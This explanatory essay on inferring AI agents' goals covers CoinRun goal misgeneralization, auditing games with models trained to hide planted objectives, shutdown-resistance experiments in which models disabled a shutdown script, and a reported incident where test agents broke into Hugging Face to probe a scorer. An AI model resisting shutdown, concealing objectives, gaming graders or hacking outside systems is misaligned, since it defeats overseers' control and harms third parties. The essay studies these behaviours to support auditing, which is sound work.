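The network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part of the network that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates suggested a different goal from the agent's moves. The researchers compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going.

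Koch and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to favour the wall and the actor had learned to move right. But the critic's estimate is a prediction, and it was correct in training because an agent beside the wall was about to touch the coin.

| What the agent might be after | Coin moved to mid-level | End wall made passable | Coin near the wall, on a ledge off the direct route (suggested test) |
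|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, wherever it is | Goes to the coin | Turns back if it has missed the coin | Climbs to the coin |
| The end wall | Runs past | Stops or comes back | Ignores the coin |
| Moving right | Runs past | Keeps going | Ignores the coin |
| The coin, which it recognises only near the wall | Runs past | Keeps going, still looking | Climbs to the coin |
| What the agent did | Usually ran past | Kept going | – |

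"Moving right" is the simplest candidate and fits both of Koch and colleagues' tests. The critic also provides some evidence against the last candidate. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so if those layers had detected coins near the wall, the critic's estimates there would probably have depended on whether a coin was present.

The 114 runs are weaker evidence against the wall as the agent's goal than they seem. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had to stop at the wall or return to it. An agent that was heading for the wall might push right to stay against it, fall through when it gave way, and fail to return because it had never learned how. That failure would reflect a missing skill, not a different goal. A better test would first train the agent on levels where it often has to turn round.

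### Cheese, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In the first maze experiment, the agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner.

In both games, a visible object had coincided with a position during training, and the agent followed the position when the two were separated. The researchers therefore tried a maze in which position didn't help. They trained the agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random, then tested it with a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape should matter, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

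Even "colour" may be the wrong description of what the agent followed. The network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the yellow star matches the yellow gem in two channels while the red gem matches it in only one. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) investigated this with tests such as a white gem against red, yellow and white lines, which use one, two and three channels respectively. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the imbalance by using red, blue and green, which use one channel each. It also keeps green and two of the shapes out of training to test how the agent responds to a new colour and new shapes.

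In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had. A designer would never have listed the displayed keys as a possible goal, but they looked like keys in the image the network received.

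### Inside a maze-solving network

All this evidence comes from behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, but in the test it could be anywhere in the maze.

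The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour, which was less simple than "goes to the corner". In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the top right corner and close to the fork. Using three such distances, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

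One of the three distances was the straight line from fork to cheese, which ignores the walls. The researchers suggested that cheese attracts the agent when it looks close, even if the route is long. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and it had no effect in several networks with different training regions.

They then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to move. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the high values appeared where the cheese was and moved when it moved.

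A signal can follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers tested these channels by replacing their numbers with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though not entirely. The effect was much smaller over the maze as a whole. In a check on 30 mazes, the probabilities of the agent's moves changed by an average of 1.26 per cent when the replacement numbers came from a random maze, and 0.88 per cent when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

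When the researchers set just one of 32,768 numbers high, at the point in one channel corresponding to a chosen square, the agent often headed for that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They then removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of a correct step along the shortest route to each square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. This control was only partial, since at 0.695 for every step the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about once in 38 attempts. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

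They could also weaken the signal. They recorded the activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more.

These edits resemble blocking the sensor in Powers's test. They show that the network detects cheese outside the corner and that this information affects its moves. When the agent passes the cheese and goes to the corner, the reason therefore cannot be a general inability to detect cheese elsewhere. Observing the agent's behaviour had not ruled out that explanation.

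The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal may be more accurately described as a record of where the cheese is. Editing them is like warming a thermostat's sensor with a lamp, because it changes what the system senses but not the setting on the dial. The researchers did not find a part of the network that stores "reach the cheese" as a target, or one that compares the cheese with the corner and chooses between them. Their results also do not transfer to the CoinRun agent, which is a different network and may never have learned to use the coin.

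### Later results, and language models

The early finding has held up in small games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents still learn the wrong goal under standard training if levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. Training mainly on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own, made the agents more robust. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels that distinguish the two goals, so it gets more practice on them. The failing agents scored well on the wrong goal, which confirmed that they had not lost their skills.

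Both this remedy and the 2 per cent of moved coins require training levels that distinguish the two goals. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards from such levels, though they still needed images of them. Their software compared images from 50 levels with moved coins against the training levels and proposed two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two example images, and after more training the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. The method is proprietary and its developers reported the result themselves, so the result needs an independent check.

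*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. It does not estimate how often this happens.

Later summaries disagree about what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as going to the coin's original location, whereas *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it as preferring a direction. The passable wall supports the second description, because the agent did not stop where the coin used to be.

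The evidence from language models is thinner. *Institutional AI* recounts an early example in which DeepMind's model Gopher had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for the values of any unknown letters. When an expression contained no unknowns, the model still asked a redundant question. It seemed to have learned to ask at least once, rather than only when a value was missing.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a closer parallel to the keys and chests. A language-model agent moved around a grid towards a goal stated in its instructions. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and in 67.3 per cent when the key lay on one of two paths. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress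 in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association.

That is plausible, but an agent might also take a key in case a door turned up. Telling the agent that the key opens nothing would help distinguish the two explanations. The behaviour is also much milder than the CoinRun agent's, because an agent can pick up a useless key and still reach its goal.

Koch and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had chosen a game in which its position never changed, but nobody has a list of everything that coincided in a language model's training text and feedback. Checking an agent's work one step at a time may also fail to expose a wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that models trained to grade individual steps of reasoning have been shown to work mainly in mathematics, and that this does not show they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over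 a long task. In CoinRun, a grader that checked only whether each jump cleared its obstacle would have found little wrong with the agent as it ran past the coin.

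## A language model with a planted objective: what auditors could find

People can still argue about what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, because nobody chose its objective. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a language model to have a particular objective and to conceal it, and a second group tries to find the objective without being told. The researchers can then test the auditors' methods by comparing what they found with the known objective. Powers could test his method in the same way because he had told his volunteers which cursor to hold steady.

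Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have biases. The researchers trained a language model to pursue whatever biases it believed its reward model had. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later round of the game, in which a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. A single hidden motivation lay behind dozens of such behaviours.

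A model with dozens of separate habits would behave the same way as one with a single objective. To tell them apart, a researcher can leave some of the behaviours out of the training examples and see whether the model shows them anyway. A model that had learned only habits would not be expected to. The auditors faced a similar difficulty, since an auditor who reports the chocolate and the tips has described the model's behaviour but not its objective.

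*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors detected the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but it concerns one model with an artificial objective, and the auditors knew there was something to find, whereas in a real audit there may be nothing.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game in which researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result once in 32 attempts on average. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so this was easier than finding a hidden objective.

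### Auditors that can play again

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill, which makes it hard to learn from human games which tools are useful. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated replacement from 2025, a language-model agent that could talk to the target model, analyse its training data and examine its internal workings. The agent found the objective planted by Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to keep pursuing its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used an outer loop to combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

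The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time. If the attempts were even roughly independent, and the outer loop could recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones, combining many attempts should have done better than this. The researchers also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the figures may overstate its performance.

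The keys to winning were a tool for searching the training data by meaning and a set of tools for reading the model's internal state. In one run, the agent used the second set to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. The viewers of the rubber band film had no internal readings to suggest hypotheses to test.

The search tool had an advantage it would rarely have elsewhere, because the game planted the behaviour by training the model on documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues took this method from the game. A good search of the training data can find the answer in writing, but a model that picks up an objective by accident has no such documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with a newer tool for reading the model's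 internals can sometimes succeed without the training data.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model's activations form a long list of numbers at each word or part of a word. A single number usually means little, because one concept affects many numbers and each number responds to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary:

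*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *a* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern and each *f* is the strength of that pattern at the word in question. With the patterns (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), for example, the list (3, 1, 2) is twice the first plus once the second. Training penalises the autoencoder both for errors in rebuilding *a* and for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any given word. Because using a pattern must reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty, many patterns correspond to something that people recognise, such as legal language or a question about chemistry. A person or, often, another language model reads passages in which a pattern is strong and labels the pattern.

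With a dictionary of labelled activation patterns, an auditor can see which patterns are active while the model answers ordinary questions. A natural language autoencoder, a newer tool, describes the activations in sentences without using a dictionary. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three tools show what is present in the activations at some point, but that does not always determine the model's answer.

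### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They trained 56 versions, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown the behaviour.

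Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. The researchers therefore trained all the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the model examples of good concealment. The stricter one also penalised confessions, and it reduced the confession rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

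The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
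| The same ways of prompting, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversations already collected by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

With ten guesses, an agent that listed common faults such as flattery would sometimes be right without investigating. Also, most of the planted behaviours are habits rather than objectives, so an agent could succeed by describing what the model did.

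The unusual prompts work because the models had learned to keep secrets only in the role of an assistant answering a user. An auditor can write the first few words of the assistant's reply and let the model continue, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to complete outside the conversation format. The last two methods also come from the original game.

These methods made no difference when the agent had to think of its own prompts. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The large gain came only when a second model supplied many different prompts, so the results of two auditors with the same access can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

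For example, the model that praised Anthropic's researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely found anything by chatting with it. When the second model had the audited model write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such people. The agent then compared how the audited model treated users from different companies. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with the milder concealment training.

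### What the internal tools added

Internal tools were key to the automated auditor's success in the original game, but prompting did better on the larger test. There, internal tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, based on the average for five such tools.

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
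| Documents | Milder method | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder method | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stricter method | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter method | −3.8 points |

Prompting had limits too. The best method, text completion with varied prompts, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents. It averaged 58 per cent overall, which implies only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, in the last row of the table, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues in which conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

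Sparse autoencoders had one clear success. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder showed patterns related to regulation and criticism of government. On the same model, though, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting methods.

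Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder picked out patterns related to the input and output format of competition problems. This was a good clue, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Altering the activations towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have. The agents spent their time investigating these confessions, though accepting them without investigation would have been worse.

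Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent finds, and they think it may narrow as agents improve. That is reasonable, since their investigator was a small model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes it as an open challenge to make internal tools highly valuable to agents.

### When the model explains itself

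A tool that seems to reveal something hidden may only reveal what the auditor could have learned by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance whether a model's explanations would be true. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model's rule depended on one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident false reason based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

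An investigating program received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with further information, and predicted the rest. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder patterns | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
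| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses gradients, which measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of the input changed slightly. It was the most accurate method when explanations were missing or false, but asking the model was better when they were true.

The best internal tool's lead depends on the comparison. A simple program that used only the ten decisions, and assumed that the rule was a tree of yes-or-no questions, scored 77.1 per cent without explanations and 78.5 per cent with false ones. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, but auditors of an ordinary model do not know what form its objective takes.

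Zhong and colleagues also examined why most internal tools failed. They calculated how much importance each tool gave to each fact in the car decision. Whether the fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance patching scores. For sparse autoencoders and for the logit lens, which translates a model's half-finished computation into words, it accounted for about 2 per cent at most. Those scores depended more on which fact was being scored. A model has to represent a car's colour to read the description, whether or not it uses the colour to decide. Researchers studying the maze network had dealt with this problem by changing the numbers that tracked the cheese and watching what the agent did.

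The weak results for some tools may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Zhong and colleagues' training had damaged the models' general abilities. They retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models whose abilities had recovered most, though the recovery may not be the cause.

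Wang and colleagues then made 163 medical models, each with a planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race. One bias was to choose low doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tried helped auditors find the racial bias, but altering the model to be more honest made the age bias harder to find. When auditors had only conversation, their success depended heavily on whether the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning (a correlation of .79). Conversation works well when a model's output reveals its objective, but auditors can't assume this will happen when the objective is concealed.

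### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planting a behaviour can leave traces that make it easier to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to keep a single word secret, such as "gold". An auditor can find the word by looking at the activations just before the model replies and picking out concepts that the conversation has not mentioned.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of its output in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it. The experiment resembles Powers's test.

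The researchers collected many such experiments and asked a second agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents were given only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved the predictions, for either of the two main models tested or for any of three families of predicting agent. The main predictor this time was a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and attempts to improve its instructions made no difference.

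The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked cause and effect in 0.6 per cent of cases. The agents could read the activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

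The result is weaker evidence about hidden objectives, because each of these behaviours had a cause in the prompt that an investigator could remove. An objective that influenced every conversation would not be in any one prompt. That might make it easier to find in the activations, as the secret word was, or it might be too diffuse to stand out.

Asking the model to predict its own behaviour does not obviously solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and they improved considerably. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those answers just as well, so there was no sign that a model could use information about its own workings that other models lacked.

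Anthropic's developers have suggested that internal tools are more useful for proposing explanations than for confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to suggest the cause of strange behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Internal tools may be most valuable for questions that auditors can't answer by changing the prompt, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it. For those questions, however, auditors usually have no independent way to check the tool's output.

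## Language-model agents that ignored a shutdown notice or left their test: what were they after

When a model produced by ordinary training does something its makers didn't ask for, investigators can't check their answer against a known objective, as auditors eventually can when the objective was planted. In 2025 some models disabled a script that was about to switch off their computer, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In both cases investigators had to propose candidate objectives and look for evidence that distinguished between them.

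### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer that the models operated by typing commands. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and finished the set. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

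The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it every time, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models had never resisted even without it. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs.

The models may be protecting their own operation. Palisade tried to test this by warning them that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, and every model it tested resisted more often. But disabling the script also lets a model finish its problems and so obey the instruction to solve them all. The models in the original experiment could therefore have been regulating at least three things: whether they stayed in operation, whether they finished the task, and whether they followed the instruction they judged to rank higher.

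### Changing the instructions

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which repeated the experiment with small changes. It counted a run as compliant only if, immediately after the notice, the model requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions included a warning that a shutdown message might come and a requirement to comply with it, the figure rose to 84 per cent.

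In the remaining 16 per cent, the model always wrote to itself that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. If that was why it resisted, an instruction that clearly put shutdown first should remove the resistance. When the team gave it such an instruction, compliance rose to 100 per cent, and it stayed there when they added that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. Compliance was also 100 per cent under the original, unclear instructions if the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these three versions.

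The table sets out what each candidate predicts for these changes and for two of Palisade's.

| Change to the experiment | If the model defends its own operation | If it defends finishing the task | If it follows the higher-ranking instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown request comes after the answers are in | Resists | Complies | Complies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied |
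| Instructions put shutdown above everything else | Resists | Resists | Complies | The same three always complied |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | Resists | Resists | Complies | The same three always complied |
| Warning that the model will never run again | Resists more | No change | No change | All the models Palisade tested resisted more |
| Instruction to allow shutdown moves from the user's message to the developer's | No change | No change | Resists less | Models resisted more |

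The first three rows count heavily against a strong drive to stay in operation. The second and third also show that these models do not defend the task unconditionally. The last row is hard to reconcile with the remaining candidate, because OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. Perhaps the models rank instructions differently from the way OpenAI intended. But an observer who infers the ranking from the behaviour can make this candidate fit any result, so the observer has to specify the ranking before the test.

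The high compliance rates also need careful interpretation. A run could fail the strict test without sabotage if the model only tried to submit its answers early or looked at the script. The clearest instructions put shutdown first and also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from explaining how to comply. A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

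None of this rules out a weak preference for staying in operation. In the simplest model of breathing, the response depends on the sum of two errors, so a large error can hide a small one. A clear instruction may likewise outweigh a mild preference without removing it, which would also explain why the warning about never running again had an effect when the instruction was less emphatic. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference is possible but considers the experiment too noisy to measure it. A better test might let a model choose freely between stopping and continuing when it has no task left and no instruction about which to do.

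### A means or an end

Staying in operation can also matter to a model only as a means to another goal. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, a reader argued that the models had recognised that shutdown would interfere with their goal, but had given more weight to explicit instructions. Since the same reasoning applies to many goals, he expected it to grow stronger as training covers longer tasks, and he doubted that developers could forbid every unwanted result one instruction at a time. One of the post's authors replied that the experiment showed only a narrow version of this, in which shutdown would prevent the model from completing a particular task, and that the results could be explained without a general tendency to stay switched on.

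Powers's soldier likewise defends the position of his arm only while he is pointing at the helicopter. A model that regulates progress on its task would protect its own operation only until the task ended. The models that complied with the shutdown notice after submitting their answers behaved this way.

Palisade's researchers largely agree. They have replied that they never attributed the resistance to a general will to survive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. But they dispute how much it proves when an instruction stops the resistance. A prompt can be worded in countless ways, so somebody can nearly always find a wording that removes a given behaviour, or one that produces it. It therefore matters how long the researchers searched, and Palisade found the resistance on about its second attempt. Its own clarified instructions worked less well than Google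 DeepMind's. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs even though Palisade had told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished.

### Newer models and an imagined examiner

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises a later Palisade study of 13 models. When given no instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction in the user's message cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

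Ambiguity poorly explains the 67 per cent, because by then the instruction explicitly addressed the conflict. Grok 4's results look more like a strong tendency to finish the task, which only the most forceful wording overcame. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite trend for the same model: resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The two reports may describe different versions of the experiment. Palisade had already found that resistance rose when the instruction moved to the developer's message.

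Thorstad points out that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models, in a single kind of task where resisting harmed nobody. He reads the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for models with clear instructions. But the rates without clear instructions still show how three capable models behave when their instructions leave a gap, as people's instructions usually do.

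A reader of Palisade's 2025 report, by Schlatter and colleagues, proposed a fourth candidate. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of problems marked by a program, and the models may act as if a program will always mark their work. He rewrote the instructions as a marking scheme. The model earned points for solving problems until a shutdown notice came, and after that only for shutting down. In comments on the report, he says that o3 and o4-mini avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs each, and codex-mini in one. With a warning much like the one about never running again, no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs.

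He had adjusted the wording while testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the most informative. He also tidied up several confusing details of the task, which may have helped. The idea still matters, because finishing a task and earning a good mark for it are different goals an agent might have. The two coincide as long as the examiner rewards finishing, but they diverged in July 2026.

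### Agents that left their test

ExploitGym tests hacking skill by giving an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

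Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The best evidence for this is the order of events. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, so if they had been acting only to obtain the answer, they had no error left to correct. Yet the attack began two days later. The agents had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Many of them could not obtain it that way. The test's creators estimate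 that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could not find a genuine solution, but it could still have passed by fooling the scorer.

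METR also examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system labelled each agent's reasons, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
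| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to support a conclusion. When the same system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record for reasons other than finding a solution. It also says it had no time to check the labels carefully. The flags the agents already had are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages.

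In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not examine the agents' actions, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Like Marken's pilot with a faulty display, they acted on wrong information.

### The mark, the group or the access

Information about the scorer was probably a means to something else. The obvious candidate is a passing mark, which would also explain the agents' interest in solutions. But that goal doesn't easily explain why agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent, which had a large budget left, hesitated to end its run early for this purpose, then agreed.

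That is also evidence against a strong drive to stay in operation. It is weaker evidence of concern for the group, because many of the volunteers had little of their budget left or believed they had spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. An agent that cared only about its score would have lost little by volunteering, though it would have gained nothing. METR found other agents sharing discoveries that brought them no benefit, and their reasoning described this as helping their peers. Some may just have been following orders, since a few agents handed out assignments and OpenAI trains its models to work together in certain settings.

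Some agents may have come to pursue access to other systems as a goal in its own right. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. But in one case METR describes, an agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no sign that the site was connected to the test. This is consistent with the agent wanting access only to improve its test score, but its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

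Researchers could distinguish these candidate motives by giving new agents the same impossible tasks and convincing evidence that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that want to pass should submit the flag and stop, while agents that want access, or want to help the others, should carry on. METR could not try this with the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. METR's judgement of motive therefore rests on records alone.

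OpenAI emphasises a different motive, calling agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Its longer technical report likewise describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But OpenAI also reports that many agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after obtaining the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two organisations agree on the main facts but differ on which motive to put first. Both motives may have been important at different times. Early searches of Hugging Face were for material related to the tests, whereas METR's labels describe agents that joined on 11 July, when the problem of the scorer had occupied the board for two days.

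OpenAI's training records add another kind of evidence. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack. This makes it more plausible that the agents were pursuing a mark, but doesn't prove it. As with the coin at the end of the level, the same rewards could have trained something else, in this case a general habit of probing for weaknesses.

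### When the system can read the disturbance

Powers's volunteers could not see the disturbance, but a language model reads it as text and may infer that it is being tested. Its response may then depend on what it infers the test is for.

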